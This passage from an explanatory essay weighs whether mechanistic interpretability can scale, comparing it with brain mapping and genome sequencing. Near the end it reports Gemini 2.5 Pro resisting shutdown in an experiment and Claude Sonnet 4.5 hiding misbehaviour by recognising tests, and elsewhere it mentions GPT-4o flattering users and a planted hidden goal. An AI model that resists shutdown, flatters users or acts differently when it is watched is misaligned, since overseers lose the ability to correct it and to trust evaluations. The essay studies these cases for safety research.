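A circuit for nested lists provided a better test. Python programmers put lists in square brackets, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The circuit estimates the depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, then compares the average to a threshold. One open bracket among 5 symbols averages 0.2, while two among 20 average only 0.1, so a long nested list can get a lower depth estimate than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that long lists would cause errors,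 and they did. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may estimate depth in a similar way.

Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and they had chosen those circuits because they looked simple. Their models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability. They have had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They conclude that using the method to interpret a frontier model fully, or to train a readable one, will be infeasible.

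"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" suggests using sparse models to study particular behaviours of ordinary ones. In an early test, researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. If this works for larger models, researchers could examine how a model refuses a request, for example, without explaining everything else it does.

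### How much of a model has anyone explained?

Lindsey and colleagues say even their successful cases capture only a "small fraction" of Claude 3.5 Haiku's mechanisms, and they don't give a percentage. The percentages researchers do report measure other things. One team got satisfying results on a quarter of the prompts it tried. In a small test model, the replacement's outputs matched the original's 50% of the time, and that figure could rise to 100% without anyone understanding the features.

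The percentage would also have no clear denominator, because mechanisms in a language model have no agreed unit and the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary that researchers choose to train. Dorkenwald and colleagues could report how much of a fly's brain they had proofread because its neurons can be counted.

Explaining one word or word fragment of a model's output with an attribution graph takes a person one to two hours. At that rate, explaining every word of a 1,000-word answer would take between half a person-year and a full one, if the method worked every time and nothing learned from one word helped with the next. Some of the work would surely carry over, but longer texts also produce larger graphs. In a summary of the research, Anthropic said it would have to improve both the method and the way people make sense of the results, perhaps with help from AI, before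 it could study the thousands of words of reasoning that modern models write.

Lindsey and colleagues think their method could sometimes catch a model reasoning in a worrying way, and they consider this a promising use. But if it found nothing wrong, they would take that as only slight evidence that the model was safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed a problem.

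## What the cases share, and what carries over to neural networks

The table compares the earlier cases with the feature maps of language models. The hours cover making the maps but not the experiments that followed.

| Case | Units mapped | Human hours per unit | What automation took over | What the map helped to show | What else this needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 neurons | Unknown (15 calendar years in all) | Almost nothing at first | Which cells the touch response needs | Killing cells with a laser |
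| Fly (FlyWire) | 139,255 neurons | About 0.5 | Most of the tracing, finding synapses | 10 of 14 neuron types that extend the feeding tube | Neuron properties from other studies |
| Mouse cortex | 84,035 neurons | 8 to 80 for one long axon | Tracing dendrites | Neurons with similar responses tend to connect | Recordings from the same mouse |
| Genome sequence | 3 billion letters | Unknown (about 15 cents a letter) | Reading letters and scoring their reliability | Little about function by itself | Gene annotation |
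| Gene catalogue | 19,433 protein-coding genes | Unknown (first pass took 13 years) | Routine transcripts, copied labels | Each protein's sequence, but often not its job | RNA and protein evidence, experiments |
| ENCODE | Nearly 1 million candidate control regions | Unknown | Much of the detection of biochemical signals | Which cells to study for an obesity variant | Changing the DNA letter |
| 6502 chip | 3,510 transistors | Under 0.1 | Deriving the circuit from hand-drawn outlines | Behaviour exact enough to run the original games | Knowing how transistors and processors work |
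| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million features | Almost none for a machine-written label | Finding and labelling features | "Sacramento" replaces "Austin" after a swap of features | Interventions on the original model |

The large savings in labour were all in making the maps. There is no evidence in these cases of a comparable reduction in the work of explaining a circuit or finding out what a gene does.

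### Ho's comparison with the Human Genome Project

Eric Ho runs Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, host Roelof Botha compared Ho's work to the Human Genome Project. Botha said that biologists had to read DNA and understand the building blocks of life, and are now starting to edit DNA. Ho replied that his team thinks about that analogy "a lot".

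Ho gave his reasons for optimism in an essay, Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. They amount to five premises:

1. Researchers have complete access to a network's weights and activity.
2. They can run as many experiments as their computing power allows.
3. Networks contain structure that people can understand.
4. Methods such as sparse autoencoders find this structure without human guidance, and work on larger networks if they get more computing power.
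5. Language models can label what these methods find, and will do it better as they improve.

If all five hold, people should be able to understand even the most capable networks by leaving most of the work to machines. Ho predicted on the podcast that the field would "figure it all out" in 2028. The essay is more careful and says that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can ultimately be explained.

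The premises about access and experiments are true, or nearly so. There is also good evidence that networks have some understandable structure. Goodfire could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activity of the DNA model Evo 2, and other researchers found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. But a few elegant mechanisms don't show that the rest of a network is equally orderly. Goodfire has also applied its methods to R1, a model with 671 billion weights. The methods still produce features at that size, but this doesn't show that the features account for what the model does. Machine-written labels are useful but imprecise.

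Reading, understanding and editing also don't follow one another as neatly as Botha suggests. In the obesity study, researchers tested their explanation by changing one DNA letter back, so the editing was part of the understanding. Ho's team can already alter an image model by adding a concept such as a dragon's wings to part of a picture. He said they had not yet managed precise edits without side effects, which suggests their understanding is still partial too.

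Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, makes a similar argument for optimism. Neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists are not deterred by those. But people did not design the mechanisms that training produced, so researchers lack the kind of parts list that helped engineers read the 6502.

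### What made sequencing cheap

Sequencing machines read fixed units, repeated one operation, and had an error rate that laboratories could check. Part of interpretability work also repeats one operation, but the field lacks fixed units and is only beginning to develop an error rate that researchers can check.

DNA has the same four bases whichever machine reads it, whereas an autoencoder's features depend partly on the random numbers used to start its training. Ho himself doubts that features and circuits are the final units, and told Sequoia Capital's hosts that fully understanding a network may require rethinking its units of computation. A field can make progress before its units are settled, as the gene catalogues show, but time spent labelling a part is wasted if a revision later removes that part from the list.

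The comparison works best for repeated operations. An autoencoder performs the same kind of calculation at any layer of a network, and labelling repeats one request to a language model for each feature. Explaining a behaviour is much less uniform. Hendrycks and Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how DeepMind researchers spent months in 2023 finding which components of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, took part in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained the model's behaviour less well. Some of this work may now be getting easier to automate. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says researchers have made some investigations systematic enough for AI agents to carry out.

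Approximation error is interpretability's closest everyday equivalent to a sequencing machine's error rate. It measures how far the activity rebuilt from features differs from the real activity, or how much worse the model performs with the rebuilt version. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that improved such measures, but then struggled to say how much the improvement mattered. A biologist who knows that 1% of the letters in a sequence are wrong knows roughly how many mistakes to expect in a gene, but a researcher can't tell from a 1% approximation error which behaviours the features fail to explain.

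*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, describes a stricter test. Suppose a feature is labeled as responding to adverbs of frequency. A researcher uses only the label to predict how active the feature should be on each word, then replaces the network's real values with the predicted ones. If the label is complete and correct, the network should perform as well as before. According to the post, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones to tell whether a new method is better than an old one.

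They can also plant an answer, as in one experiment where researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. This is the closest equivalent to sequencing known DNA. But each planted goal gives only one success or failure, so estimating an error rate for a map of millions of features would take a great many planted goals.

### Checking 34 million features

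The labor required depends heavily on how much checking people do. As an illustration, not a forecast, a dictionary of 34 million features would be slightly larger than the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If a person spent half an hour on each feature, as the fly's proofreaders did on each neuron, the work would take 17 million hours, or 8,500 person-years. Even this may be too low, because the proofreaders spent that time correcting each neuron's shape, not finding out what it does.

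If people check a random 1% of the features and trust the software for the rest, they have to study 340,000 features, which takes 85 person-years. They could judge the general quality of the labels with far fewer. A random sample of 10,000 would take 2.5 person-years and give the share of wrong labels to within about one percentage point.

But examining a random 1% of features is a very poor way to find a few dangerous ones. If the dictionary contains ten dangerous features, the sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>). With 100 the chance is 63%, and it reaches 95% only with about 300. A team could spend 85 person-years on the sample, find nothing dangerous, and still be unable to rule out 200 dangerous features among those it had not examined.

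In practice, people would ask a language model to choose which features to check. Suppose that it flags 90% of the dangerous features and 1% of the harmless ones. If there are ten dangerous features, people would have about 340,000 features to check, nine of them dangerous. A random sample of the same size would contain 0.1 dangerous features on average. The gain is ninetyfold, but it depends on the assumed 90% detection rate, which nobody can measure without a good collection of features already known to be dangerous.

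The model would probably do worst on rare features. If a feature is active on one word in a billion, 100 million words of text have only about a 10% chance of containing an example, so the model would usually have nothing to base a label on. The feature may not even be in the dictionary, because an autoencoder gains little from learning a pattern that almost never appears in its training data. The AI Frontiers essay similarly objects that compressing a model into any summary discards unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

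The fly teams faced a milder version of this problem, because most of the fragments they left unattached had too few synapses to do much on their own. We can't assume the same of a rarely active feature in a neural network, because it might respond to a hidden trigger.

### Full access without understanding

The discouraging argument starts from the same complete access that Ho counts as an advantage. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) asked readers to imagine that researchers could measure every connection in a neural circuit, all of its activity, and every change in its connections while an animal behaved. They then asked how researchers would get from those data to an understanding.

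Artificial networks already offer all this and more, since researchers also know the learning rule and every example used in training. Yet Gao and Ganguli wrote that a meaningful understanding of how these networks work "still eludes us". Their observation supports the following argument:

1. The most that a mapping project can deliver is a complete record of a system's parts, connections and activity.
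2. Researchers already have such a record for artificial networks.
3. They do not understand those networks.
4. A complete record is therefore not enough for understanding.

The conclusion is probably right, but it is narrower than the claim that maps bring no understanding. The worm's wiring diagram was not enough to explain the touch response, but Chalfie still found it indispensable. The premise about what a map can deliver is also open to question, because a network's weights give a complete record of its neurons, but neurons may be the wrong parts to map. A map of better parts might be much more helpful. The third premise has become less true since 2015, because researchers can now explain some individual behaviours, such as how a model works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas.

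Gao and Ganguli took their standard for understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that we understand a theory if we can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. For example, an engineer can say a good deal about how a fluid will flow without simulating it. By this standard, a perfect simulation of a brain would not amount to understanding if we could predict behaviour only by running it. This is stricter than Jain and Lichtman's proposal, which would accept a model that predicts the effects of interventions even if nobody could follow how it works. OpenAI's small circuit for nested lists meets the stricter standard, because the researchers could predict its errors on long lists from the way it works.

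Gao and Ganguli also doubted that understanding requires complete data. In their theory of neural recordings, the number of neurons researchers need to record grows with the logarithm of the task's complexity, which is roughly the number of distinct activity patterns the task could produce. Other things being equal, a task with 10,000 possible patterns needs only twice as many recorded neurons as a task with 100. They found support in recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions. However, the theory is about recovering the overall pattern of activity, not the mechanism behind it. It also applies only to activity during the task, so it doesn't help with a hidden trigger that the task never sets off.

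### Cheap interventions and hard questions

One reply to the discouraging argument is that researchers can intervene on networks exactly, easily and repeatedly, which they cannot do with brains. A researcher can change one feature in a language model by a chosen amount, run the same text again, and then undo the change, whereas nobody can return a worm to exactly its earlier state. Goodfire uses this contrast to argue that networks should be easier to understand than biological systems.

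Gao and Ganguli noted that researchers could do virtually any experiment they wished on artificial networks, but by 2015 this freedom had not brought understanding. Researchers now have better ideas about which experiments to try, partly because dictionaries of features give them candidates to test.

Even fast experiments can't cover every combination of parts when a network has enough of them. Testing every ordered pair of 30 million features once would take 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> experiments, or about 28,500 years at 1,000 a second. Testing pairs may not be enough either, because a network can have several parts that do the same job, as the minimal cell's ancestor did, so removing any one of them has little effect. Google DeepMind lists this kind of self-repair among its reasons for thinking complete reverse engineering is far out of reach.

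Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, makes the difficulty more precise. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) analyses many of the questions researchers ask about circuits, such as which smallest set of neurons is enough to produce a given output. Suppose a network has 302 neurons, like the worm, and the smallest set has ten. There are about 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible sets of ten, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 47,000 years.

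A clever method might not need to test every set. But Adolfi and colleagues proved that many of these questions are intractable, meaning that no method can answer them quickly for every network. Here "quickly" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. The proofs assume, as most computer scientists do, that a large family of hard problems has no fast general solution. Many of the questions are also inapproximable, so no fast method can even guarantee an answer close to the best one. The proofs are for multi-layer perceptrons, which are layers of simple neurons without attention. Language models contain such layers as well as attention, so their circuits are unlikely to be easier to find in general.

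Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had reached a similar conclusion about explaining minds through their circuits in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*. They argued that even if neuroscientists could overcome every practical obstacle to collecting data, making sense of it would remain computationally intractable.

Adolfi and colleagues also found that some more modest questions can be answered quickly. One of these asks for a circuit that works and contains at least one part it can't do without. Suppose a researcher switches off the network's parts in a fixed order. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so it must stop working at some step, and the circuit that remained just before that step needed the part switched off next. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a step in about 25 tests, even with 30 million features. The search identifies one part that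 matters, but the resulting circuit explains very little because it may still contain millions of unnecessary parts.

These worst-case results show only that some networks are hard to analyse, and trained networks may not be among them. Many scheduling problems are also intractable in the worst case, yet airlines still produce timetables, because real problems have structure that software can exploit and a timetable doesn't have to be the best possible one. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers used automatic search to find small circuits in their sparse models. They had no proof that these were the smallest, but they didn't need one to explain how the circuits worked.

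The results weigh heavily against a general guarantee, which enumerative safety would need. If a search method that works on most networks finds no dangerous circuit in a particular one, that network may be safe, or it may be one of the hard cases where the method fails. Developers could accidentally make hard cases more common. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points out that using an interpretability method to correct a model creates pressure for the model's flaws to take forms the method can't detect.

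### The dispute over complete reverse engineering

In the AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should assume complete reverse engineering will fail. They compare a language model to the weather, which meteorologists study through large-scale patterns instead of single molecules. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph. If that were possible, they suggest, engineers could have built a much smaller model in the first place.

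This is a strong argument against finding a short explanation of everything a model does, but few researchers are looking for one. Engineers understand the 6502 through a hierarchy of short explanations. Much of a language model's size may also come from the facts it stores. A few sentences can explain how to find things in an encyclopedia, however long it is.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, citing a 2020 study of saliency maps, which are supposed to show the parts of an input that influenced a decision. The maps barely changed when researchers set whole layers of the network to random values, so they could not have been showing what the network had learned. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent", which is too harsh on the science but fairer on its practical value for safety. Potts, who supports the field, says he has no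 safety success story to point to. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without using a circuit as far as the public knows.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach, in which researchers detect, strengthen or suppress patterns of activity across many neurons. This approach may well control a model's behaviour without explaining how the patterns arise.

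*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that complete understanding is still worth pursuing. It compares present methods to finding a bug by making a program print occasional messages, and full understanding to using a debugger, which shows everything the program is doing. Someone who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to predict when it will stop working on a future model.

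As evidence of progress, the author compares two circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. One, published in 2022, included more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. OpenAI's newer circuits have about half a dozen channels and neurons. The author acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI trained new models to be readable while the 2022 team explained an existing one. The author's next goal is a fully readable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, but he or she admits that a full understanding of neural networks may be impossible.

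According to one reply to the post, even being certain why a model gave a single answer requires knowledge of the whole model. A person could study only the relevant parts, but would then have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model could invalidate the explanation. This objection applies to proof more than to ordinary scientific confidence. Nobody has ruled out every other influence on the worm's touch response, yet the explanation still predicts what happens when a cell is missing.

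Google DeepMind's team takes a position between the two. It regards complete reverse engineering as one of several approaches that might work, although Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version is "probably dead". The team now judges its work by whether it helps with a specific, testable task, and tries the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down in an experiment, the researchers read its written reasoning and traced the resistance to confusion over which of two instructions took priority. After they clarified the instructions, the model complied every time.

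The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model appeared to misbehave 0% of the time, but it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The true rate could be higher, because they had only partly suppressed the recognition. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model, but they still learned something important that testing from the outside had missed.

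A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that important discoveries seldom come from work chosen for its likely usefulness, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The worm project fits this view, because Brenner set out to map a whole nervous system without knowing which behaviours the map would explain. It also shows that an ambitious project can be useful before it is finished, since Chalfie and colleagues published their account of the touch circuit in 1985, a year before the complete diagram appeared.
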